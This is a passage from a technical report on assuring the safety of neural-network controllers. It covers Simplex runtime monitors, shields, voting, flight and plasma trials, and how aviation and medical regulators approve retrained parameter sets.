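If the plant starts in a recoverable state, the next state is also recoverable, because the monitor checks it before accepting the network's command, and the backup, when it acts, keeps the plant within the set of recoverable states. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the plant always stays safe.

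The safety argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for any seed, for a half-trained network and for a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the primary controller without repeating the safety verification, although they still want some confidence in it.

### What the guarantee depends on

Suppose the 1 kg cart from the earlier sections moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its motor can push with at most 1 newton in either direction. Full braking stops the cart within v²/2 = 2 metres, so the engineer has to make the backup take over at least 2 metres from the wall. Errors in the model, the sensors or the switch increase this distance.

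| Condition of the real cart | Measured distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| Exact model, perfect sensors, instant switch | 2.00 m |
| Position sensor reads 0.1 m too far from the wall | 2.10 m |
| Speed sensor reads 0.1 m/s too low | 2.21 m |
| Switching takes 0.1 s while the network accelerates at full force | 2.41 m |
| Brakes 20% weaker than in the model | 2.50 m |
| All four errors together | 3.34 m |

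With all four errors and a monitor set to 2 metres, the cart would hit the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. An engineer therefore shrinks the recoverable set by a safety margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that sets this margin from the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step.

A small recoverable set is safe but makes the network less useful. If the backup braked with only half the available force, it would have to take control 4 metres from the wall, and a network that needed to work close to the wall would rarely stay in control. The choice of network also matters, because one may approach the boundary far more often than another.

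Engineers can compute the recoverable set before operation, for example as a level set of a Lyapunov function. For complicated plants, this usually gives a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that it brings the plant safely to a known refuge, such as a standstill for a car or a circular holding path for an aircraft. Simulation can handle more complicated plants, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

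A monitor that checks recovery paths by online simulation can work with an unverified backup controller. The monitor stores the last recovery path that passed its check, and the plant follows that path if the backup proposes a bad one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that this arrangement is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In their simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided all collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

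The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex architecture, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. They add a way to switch back and retrain the network during operation. Switching back as soon as the danger passes can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators. Many designs therefore wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable set.

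### Five networks that never collided in testing

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues show why a network with good test results may still need protection. They trained more than 250 networks on each of two simulated navigation tasks, changing only the random seed. The five best networks they selected in the simpler task, Particle World, reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials, and none collided in 100 random trials. But the verifier Marabou found inputs for which every one of them would act unsafely.

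A test of 100 trials can easily miss such inputs. In a later evaluation, the five networks had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are rates per trial, even the worst network would complete 100 trials without a collision more than half the time.

Corsi and colleagues protect the networks with a shield, a program that checks each proposed action against a logical formula, such as one stating that the robot never collides, and replaces any action that would violate it. The shield prevented every collision, but checking every action made the controller 31 to 40 times slower. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, so most of the checking time was spent on actions that were already safe.

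To save time, they map out in advance where each network needs the shield:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates which ones are safe.
2. Marabou checks the regions that seem safe and moves any with a counterexample to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but does not weaken the guarantee.
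4. During operation, the controller calls the shield only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

| Task | Slowdown with the shield always on | Share of steps with the shield on after mapping | Slowdown after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Navigation without a map | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.3% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The seed made a large difference in the second task. One network needed the shield in 1.3% of steps and another in 62%, although both were among the five best. The researchers skipped the formal check for this task, so its maps rely on sampling and give only a probabilistic guarantee.

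The faster method also loses an important advantage of the Simplex architecture. A shield that checks every action works with any network, but a map of safe regions applies only to the weights that Marabou analysed. If an engineer installs a retrained network and keeps the old map, the shield may be off where the new network is dangerous. In Particle World, the verification needed to make a new map took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors. An engineer who retrains often may prefer the slower shield if the plant leaves enough time between decisions.

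Both versions also need an accurate description of how the robot moves and a formula that captures everything the engineer means by safety.

### Linear controllers as a shield

A shield can use the linear controllers of classical control theory. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build one without examining the neural network. They generate a family of linear-quadratic regulators by randomly changing the cost matrices and the plant model. A program then searches for a schedule that assigns one regulator to each block of 100 time steps. For each schedule, it computes all the states the plant can reach from a box of starting states when random noise stays within fixed bounds. The schedule passes if none of these states is unsafe at any point in the run.

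In operation, the shield compares the network's action with the scheduled regulator's. It accepts the network's action if every possible next state either lies in the starting box or is one the regulator could have reached under the noise assumed in the proof. Outside the starting box, the network can therefore deviate from the regulator only as far as the assumed noise exceeds the real noise. For a pendulum, for example, the proof covered noise of up to 0.015 per step. If the real noise never exceeded 0.005, the network could move the next state up to 0.010 away from where the regulator would have put it.

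Xiong and Jagannathan also keep the shield on during training, and they had no safety violations on any plant they trained on. Without the shield, a standard training algorithm broke the safety limits 959 times on a cart with a pole and 864,467 times on a drone in wind. Shielding during training matters on real hardware because it covers every intermediate set of weights. The shielded networks also earned more reward than the unshielded ones on 19 of 24 plants.

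The largest plant verified has 896 states, and verification took about 49 minutes on average. The plant consists of 32 stacked copies of one helicopter model with 28 states, so it is probably easier to verify than a single machine with 896 states. The proof assumes linear dynamics and bounded noise, and it covers only 500 or 1,000 time steps. Engineers can approximate a nonlinear plant by a linear one and count the approximation error as noise, but this leaves the network less room to operate.

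Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, derive the backup controller from the network. Their program searches for a simple formula that imitates the network and can be proved safe. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program found the formula −12.05η − 5.87ω. A solver then found a set of states that the pendulum cannot leave under this formula, and the monitor keeps the network-controlled pendulum inside that set.

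With limits of 30° on the angle and 30° per second on the speed, the unshielded network broke the limits 41 times in 1,000 simulated runs. The shield prevented all 41 violations by changing 414 of five million actions. Although the formula comes from one network, the proof concerns only the formula and the pendulum, so the shield would also protect a network trained from another seed. It might change that network's actions more often, because the formula imitates the original network.

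### Voting among several networks

Engineers can also run several networks and let them vote, as in the taxi study. If three networks each fail in 1% of situations and their failures are independent, at least two fail together in only 0.03%.

The benefit of voting shrinks quickly if failures coincide. Suppose all three networks fail together in 0.2% of situations, and each fails independently in another 0.8%. Each network still fails 1% of the time, but the vote fails about 0.22% of the time, seven times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

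John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs separately from the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Some inputs were hard for many of the programmers, even though they had not copied one another's mistakes.

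Neural networks from different seeds usually have even more in common, because they share the same training data, reward and simulation. Voting can remove errors that depend on the seed, but not a flaw that every network has at the same inputs. The alternating loops of the DDQN navigation controllers may occur at different inputs from one network to another, so a vote could break some of them, but an engineer would have to test for that.

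Voting is also difficult when commands are continuous, because there may be no majority and the voter has to combine different numbers. Averaging controllers that each work well can produce one that doesn't. For example, if a plant's input sets the rate of change of its acceleration a, and its position and velocity are x and v, the controllers −80x − 10v − 10a and −0.5x − v − a both stabilise it, but their average, −40.25x − 5.5v − 5.5a, makes it unstable. The combined controller therefore needs its own stability proof or margin test, just as a single network does.

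### Trials on aircraft and plasma

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 is a backup controller in service, with the pilot as the primary controller. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and, if that path comes too close to the terrain, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

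Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, they counted an activation as a nuisance if it came 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment for a recovery. If a neural network were flying instead of a pilot, the operator might still object to early interventions that kept ruining the mission.

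The system also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, so a network that replaced the pilot would land without this protection. It also stays off if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that changed its own weights during flight. The network added corrections to a conventional controller to keep the aircraft flyable after damage, and the pilot could return to conventional control. In one series of flights, NASA simulated a jammed tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft developed a tendency to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it. NASA judged the adaptation by how well it separated pitch from roll and made the aircraft follow a reference model, which are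 measures of performance rather than stability margins. The flights give evidence about one adaptation process under particular failures.

The US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force tested machine-learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and the aircraft flew simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the learned controllers off but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA's announcement gives no gain, phase or delay margins.

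The trial shows that a team can revise learned controllers quickly when a trusted backup is on board. It gives much weaker evidence about the reliability of any one version, because the software kept changing. Even 21 failure-free flights with identical software would leave a 95% upper bound of 13% on the failure rate per flight.

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that neural networks had controlled the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The researchers trained each network in a simulator and kept its weights fixed during the experiment. A conventional controller started the plasma and then handed over to the network, which set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The researchers reported how accurately the networks held the plasma's position, shape and current, but not how much extra gain or delay the control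 loops would tolerate.

During training, the researchers steered the networks away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. This reduces the risk from a wrong plant model for every network trained this way, but it doesn't prove that a network from another seed would also work. The team could accept more risk than an aircraft operator because the experiments were short and losing control would end a plasma discharge without endangering a crew.

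### A proof that did not survive the move to hardware

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested the Simplex argument in a ground-robot trial, reported in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (October 2026). They wanted a delivery robot to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it would have to on a pavement. They used two versions of a conventional path-following controller as backups. Computing a recoverable set for each took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

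To provoke failures, the tests used the same conventional controller as the primary, with its steering commands reversed. The monitor predicted the robot's future state and switched to the backup if the predicted state was not recoverable. The table gives the robot's largest distance from the path, as a range over the configurations tested.

| Prediction time | Simulation with the model from the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
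|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.96 to 0.98 m | 1.8 to 3.3 m | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.67 to 0.81 m | up to 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.40 to 0.47 m | 0.42 to 0.68 m |

In 4,000 simulated runs with the model from the proof, a prediction time of one control step (0.05 seconds) was always enough. The same setting let the real robot stray more than 5 metres. The model describes only the geometry of the motion and leaves out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. Only a prediction time of 0.75 seconds kept the robot within 1 metre in every configuration, because a longer prediction time makes the monitor switch earlier.

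The longer prediction time restores safety in the tests but weakens the claim that the guarantee holds for any network. Jäger and colleagues found this time by testing with reversed steering, and a network that turned the robot away from the path faster than reversed steering did could need an even longer one. They propose including the missing physics when computing the recoverable set, which would make the guarantee independent of the primary controller again.

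They then used the monitor to protect a neural network that they had trained on recordings of a person driving the robot. With a prediction time of 0.6 seconds, the robot completed three runs on an urban test track and strayed at most 0.41 metres. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the backup intervened about once per run and for at most 1.05 seconds. In the earlier tests on circular tracks, the monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, well within the control step of 50 milliseconds.

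The researchers measured distances and recovery times, but not the network's gain, phase or delay margins. The three runs also tested only one parameter set. Even for that network, three runs without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% per run.

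## What approval rules require

Before an aircraft with a neural controller can carry passengers, the manufacturer has to submit its proofs, test results and monitor design to an authority. The authority then approves one particular design.

### What an approval covers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a type design, which consists of the drawings and specifications that define one configuration of the aircraft. For software, the manufacturer records the exact version on board and links it to its requirements, reviews and tests. A neural controller's weights are part of that version, so changing even one weight creates a new version that the manufacturer must identify, check and release.

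A second acceptable parameter set is therefore a new item, even if it differs from the first only in the order of its neurons. The effect of the change determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to renew. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and major otherwise. Reordering the neurons should count as minor, because the controller still computes the same function. Training from a new seed can change the controller's response anywhere, so the manufacturer would have to show that the response had not changed before treating the change as minor.

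Under DO-178C, the software standard that the FAA and its European counterpart accept, a manufacturer may keep a file of parameters apart from the program that reads it. The two may be verified separately if tests have shown that the program handles every permitted file correctly. If the weights were kept in such a file, the program would not need to be verified again after retraining. Most of the verification work would remain, however, because the program only multiplies and adds numbers, and the controller's behaviour comes almost entirely from the weights.

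The rule on flutter, a vibration that airflow can cause in a flexible airframe, is more specific about changes. In the reprint by CustomsMobile, manufacturers must repeat full-scale flight flutter tests after a modification unless they have shown that it has an insignificant effect on stability against such vibration. A bound on the difference between two networks could help show this. Suppose the control loop multiplies a structural vibration by 0.3 at the frequency where a factor of 1 would make it unstable, which gives a gain margin of 10.5 dB. If the new network responds at most 10% more strongly at that frequency, at least 9.6 dB remains.

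Minor changes can also add up to a significant change in stability margins over several years, as aircraft engineers know from ordinary upgrades. Ten updates that each raise a loop's gain by 5% raise it by 63% together, or 4.2 dB, which uses up most of a 6 dB margin. A manufacturer that retrains repeatedly should therefore compare each new controller with the one the authority originally examined, as well as with the previous version.

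### Margins in the rules for transport aircraft

Junnarkar and colleagues motivate their disk-margin method by stating that gain and phase margins are part of FAA regulations. They cite Part 25, the US airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, without naming a section.

The closest match is section 25.629 on aeroelastic stability, which covers flutter and other effects of air loads on a flexible structure. Its text on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires an aircraft to have "a proper margin of stability" at all speeds up to its design dive speed, but does not give that margin in decibels or degrees.

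Numerical stability margins appear in separate guidance. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least 60° in either direction. Both apply to the airframe's structural vibrations, with each feedback loop considered individually. Above the dive speed, the margins may decrease gradually, reaching zero at the edge of a larger speed range. The FAA notes that the document does not have the force of law, and a manufacturer may use other criteria if it can justify them.

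European rules have a similar division. In a conference talk, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) named the corresponding section, 25.629, as the main requirement for aeroelastic stability, with acceptable means of compliance printed after it.

Several other US stability rules describe how an aircraft must move. The FAA's *Section 25.171* (2023) requires transport aircraft to be stable in pitch, roll and yaw. eCFR's *§ 29.181 Dynamic stability* requires short oscillations to die out in one category of helicopters. eCFR's *§ 23.2145 Stability* has similar requirements for small aeroplanes. A controller could meet such rules with hardly any margin, because an oscillation can die out on the aircraft as tested and still grow after a small change in gain or delay.

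Junnarkar and colleagues are therefore right that the FAA expects gain and phase margins, at least for structural vibrations. But the aeroelastic rule itself requires only a "proper" margin, and the FAA can accept a different justification for that margin.

### The 6 dB and 45° requirement

The stability margins that flight-control engineers usually quote come from military aircraft. *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) gives them as 6 dB of gain and 45° of phase at the most critical configuration and flight condition, and attributes them to the US military specification MIL-F-9490D and its successor, SAE AS94900. The margins may fall by up to 50% when engineers evaluate the effect of large uncertainties in the aircraft's response.

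The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) ended the use of the military specification for new designs and directed designers to the standard from SAE, the engineering standards organisation. The contents list of a revised edition of that standard still includes a table of gain and phase margin requirements.

The 1975 military specification sets different margins for different frequencies and speeds. The table's last column gives a balanced disk margin that would guarantee both values.

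| Oscillations covered | Gain margin | Phase margin | Disk margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz, at the aircraft's limit speed | ±3 dB | ±20° | 0.353 |
| Below 0.06 Hz, at operating speeds | ±4.5 dB | ±30° | 0.536 |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first structural vibration, at operating speeds | ±6 dB | ±45° | 0.828 |
| Above the first structural vibration, at operating speeds | ±8 dB | ±60° | 1.155 |
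| Structural vibrations, FAA guidance for transport aircraft | 6 dB | ±60° | 1.155 |

These sizes come from solving the first section's formulas for the disk size, which gives 2 tan(φ/2) for a phase margin of φ and 2(g − 1)/(g + 1) for a gain factor of g. The size is 0.828 for a 45° phase margin and 0.665 for a 6 dB gain margin, which is a factor of 1.995. The larger size guarantees both requirements and raises the guaranteed gain margin to 7.7 dB.

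Junnarkar and colleagues certified a disk margin of 0.353 for the rod on a cart, less than half of the 0.828 needed for the main requirement. It matches only the lowest requirement in the table, which applies at the limit speed to oscillations that take more than about 17 seconds per cycle. Even halving the main requirement to 3 dB and 22.5° would call for a disk margin of 0.398. This gap is not a criticism of their method, since the cart is not an aircraft and they present 0.353 as an adjustable choice. But their experiment does not show what a network would achieve with the margin that flight-control engineers normally need. Networks required to have a margin of 0.353 already earned a quarter less reward than unconstrained networks, and requiring 0.828 would probably reduce the reward further.

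A controller can meet the 6 dB and 45° requirement even if its certified disk is smaller than 0.828. Far from zero, the one-neuron controller from the section on trained networks behaves like u = −2x and has a disk margin of 0.667, which guarantees a phase margin of only 37°. But its phase margin, calculated separately, is 60°, and it tolerates any increase in gain and a decrease of 6.02 dB, so it meets the requirement.

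Passing the classical requirement can also give false confidence, because engineers check one feedback path at a time and keep the others at their nominal values. The simplified spinning satellite from the first section would pass easily, although small opposite changes at its two inputs make it unstable. For a network that controls several inputs, an authority would learn more from a disk margin that covers them together.

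The military specification already covers nonlinearity, which is one difficulty of neural controllers. Manufacturers have to include major nonlinear effects, such as an actuator's limited speed, in the analysis, and the accompanying advice is to measure the loop's response at different amplitudes when using simulation. Engineers can apply the same procedure to a neural controller, but they have to measure its margins at more amplitudes and operating points than for a nearly linear one.

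### A helicopter with standard and relaxed margins

A controller that corrects gusts more strongly usually has a smaller gain margin. Mansur and colleagues tested this trade-off on a modified Black Hawk helicopter by optimising two sets of control gains to reject disturbances as well as possible. One set had to keep the standard margins of 6 dB in gain and 45° in phase, while the other could have smaller margins, with a gain margin as low as 4 dB. Both also had to satisfy the top level of the handling requirements, so an engineer who looked only at those requirements could have accepted either.

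Two pilots then flew both versions in hover and at low speed. They found the version with standard margins more natural and predictable. The one with relaxed margins felt "nervous", and they tended slightly to overcontrol it. Two pilots are too few to settle the minimum margins, and an earlier programme on another helicopter had suggested that handling could be good below the standard ones. The flights still suggest that margins can affect how an aircraft feels in normal use, well before it becomes unstable.

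Before the comparison, the researchers checked their computer model against flight measurements, using an initial set of gains. They injected a signal whose frequency changed slowly into the controls and recorded the aircraft's response.

| Axis | Gain margin, model | Gain margin, flight | Phase margin, model | Phase margin, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 11.4 dB | 9.2 dB | 48.9° | 49.8° |
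| Roll | 7.3 dB | 7.0 dB | 54.6° | 53.4° |
| Yaw | 13.2 dB | 5.5 dB | 56.1° | 47.1° |

In yaw, the model overestimated the gain margin by 7.7 dB, and the real value was below the required 6 dB. The researchers traced the difference to an aircraft motion that the model left out. They had already corrected the model with flight data, and it had 22 states, far more than the plants in the neural-network proofs. A valid proof about that model could therefore have certified a margin that the helicopter did not have.

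This kind of error is in the model of the plant, so a manufacturer does not have to rediscover it after every retraining. Once flight tests reveal the missing motion and engineers add it to the model, they can check later parameter sets against the updated model. Each new controller may still excite another motion that earlier tests did not reveal, particularly if it reacts faster than its predecessor.

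### Aviation documents on machine learning

The margin requirements apply regardless of how engineers found the control gains. Documents written for machine learning could add requirements on training. For the choice among acceptable parameter sets, it matters whether these documents cover repeatability, random seeds, selection among candidates and retraining.

The most detailed of them is EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA asks applicants for evidence that they can reproduce the training process and for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. Repeating a run with the same seed, data and software may recover the same weights, which helps with record-keeping but gives no information about other seeds. The stability analysis covers what happens when something changes, and EASA mentions random initialisation as one possible source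 of instability. EASA does not prescribe a number of training runs or an acceptable spread between them.

EASA also asks applicants to justify how they select a model and to put the trained model under configuration control. EASA's paper covers models that are trained by supervised or unsupervised learning and do not change in operation. A network trained to imitate an existing controller could fit this scope, but one trained by reinforcement learning would not.

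In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026. The proposal is the first step towards turning the concept paper's approach into regulatory material. It is a general framework that EASA intends to apply to individual fields of aviation through further rulemaking.

The FAA published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that keep learning in operation, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it has no technical criteria for seeds or for choosing between trained models. A manufacturer still has to agree on these criteria with the FAA for each project.

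SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It focuses first on models trained by supervised learning and frozen before installation. The standard was still a draft in 2025, so manufacturers cannot treat its provisions on repeatability, random seeds, selection or retraining as settled.

ASTM International's standard F3269, last revised in 2021, takes a different approach. It describes how a runtime monitor and a backup can bound the behaviour of a function too complex to verify in the usual way. The safety argument rests on the monitor and backup, so the standard does not need to regulate how engineers train the network. The argument remains valid after retraining as long as its assumptions hold and the monitor's settings do not depend on the controller used to test them. In the ground-robot trial, the settings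 did depend on that controller.

| Document | Repeatability of training | Random seeds | Choice among candidates | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | evidence required | a possible source of instability, with no set number of runs | applicant justifies the selection | change control for a frozen model |
| FAA roadmap | no criteria | no criteria | no criteria | separates frozen systems from those that keep learning |
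| ARP6983/ED-324 | draft | draft | draft | draft |
| ASTM F3269 | outside its method | outside its method | outside its method | monitor's evidence stays valid if its assumptions hold |

An applicant could satisfy EASA's request for reproducible training with one seed, without learning how networks trained from other seeds behave. It would be useful to also require a minimum number of seeds and a report of the margins and failures of every run. This would take little extra computation for small controllers, and the authority could see whether the submitted network was typical or had done unusually well by chance.

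### Approval in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some later changes to a medical device when it first approves the device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024.

The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan. It describes the planned changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If a new version stays within the plan and meets the agreed criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours could allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the software finds at least an agreed share of the tumours in a separate test set. Using the software to look for a different disease would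 need a new submission.

The FDA approves a range of parameter sets that do not yet exist. The manufacturer still has to test every version it releases, so good past results from the training process are not enough. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the retraining and the acceptance tests but lets the manufacturer choose the number of seeds. A manufacturer could train many candidates and submit the best one to the final test, but it would have to choose that one without using the test data.

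A similar plan for an aircraft controller could fix the plant model, network structure and training procedure. Each new parameter set might need a proved disk margin of 0.828 and simulated flights without failures. The plan would no longer apply if the manufacturer changed the actuators or extended the permitted speeds. The authority would also have to approve the program that checks the margin, because that program would become critical to safety.

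Statistical tests in such a plan have to allow for the number of updates. If a process produced 20 controllers that each fail in 5% of flights, the chance that at least one would pass a test of 59 failure-free flights is 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, each update would need 117 failure-free flights. Sound proofs of stability need no such correction for the number of updates.

### Approving each parameter set or the process

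The strongest reason to approve each set of weights separately is that training can produce controllers with the same score but very different faults. In the taxi study, an authority that examined one reliable network and then accepted any network from the same process would have taken an 18% risk with each update. Approving a single set of weights is also practical, because a manufacturer can copy those weights exactly into every aircraft.

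The case for approving a process rests on how aviation treats physical parts. No two pieces of metal are identical, so the rules for structures combine control of the production method with statistics and inspection. Section 25.605, as published on eCFR, requires fabrication methods that produce consistently sound structures, with an approved process specification where the method needs close control. A test program must support each new method.

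Section 25.613 adds a statistical requirement. If the failure of a single part would destroy a component's structural integrity, the material must have at least the assumed strength with 99% probability, at 95% confidence. If other parts can take over the load, the required probability is 90%. If the same rule applied to training and we counted only passes and failures, 299 training runs without a bad controller would meet the stricter requirement and 29 would meet the other, but the taxi process would meet neither.

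The comparison with materials is limited because a manufacturer can copy the same controller into every aircraft. If 1% of castings are weak and each of 100 aircraft contains one casting, an average of one aircraft will have a weak casting. If 1% of training runs give a bad controller and the manufacturer copies one run's weights into 100 aircraft, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are unsafe. The expected number of unsafe aircraft is the same, but a fault in the whole fleet is much harder to contain. A 99% success rate also falls far short of what authorities require when failures are dangerous. The FAA treats a combination of failures as extremely improbable only if it occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing such risks in systems that include flight controls.

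Even for castings, approving the process does not replace inspecting the product. Under section 25.621, a manufacturer can use a critical casting without an extra strength factor if it qualifies and monitors the process. It still has to inspect the whole surface of every casting, examine important internal areas and test one casting under load. If it has less evidence about the process, it can use a casting at least 1.25 times as strong as otherwise required, but it has to load-test three. Similarly, a manufacturer with little experience of a training process could accept a larger stability margin in return for approval. That margin would cover some of the uncertainty about the plant, but it would not protect against a network that steers towards an obstacle.

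An authority can avoid part of this problem by approving a family of controllers on the basis of a proof. If the network's structure guarantees stability for every set of weights, the authority can examine the proof once instead of estimating how often training fails. The manufacturer would still have to check performance and collision avoidance for each new version, and the approval would lapse if the plant changed so that the proof's assumptions no longer held.

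Approving the individual parameter set is the better choice for a controller that stays frozen for years, because the authority examines exactly what will fly and approval is needed only once. A manufacturer that retrains every month benefits more from approval of a family or a change plan. Its plan should still require a check of every new parameter set, since the next seed can produce a bad controller even if earlier seeds produced good ones.
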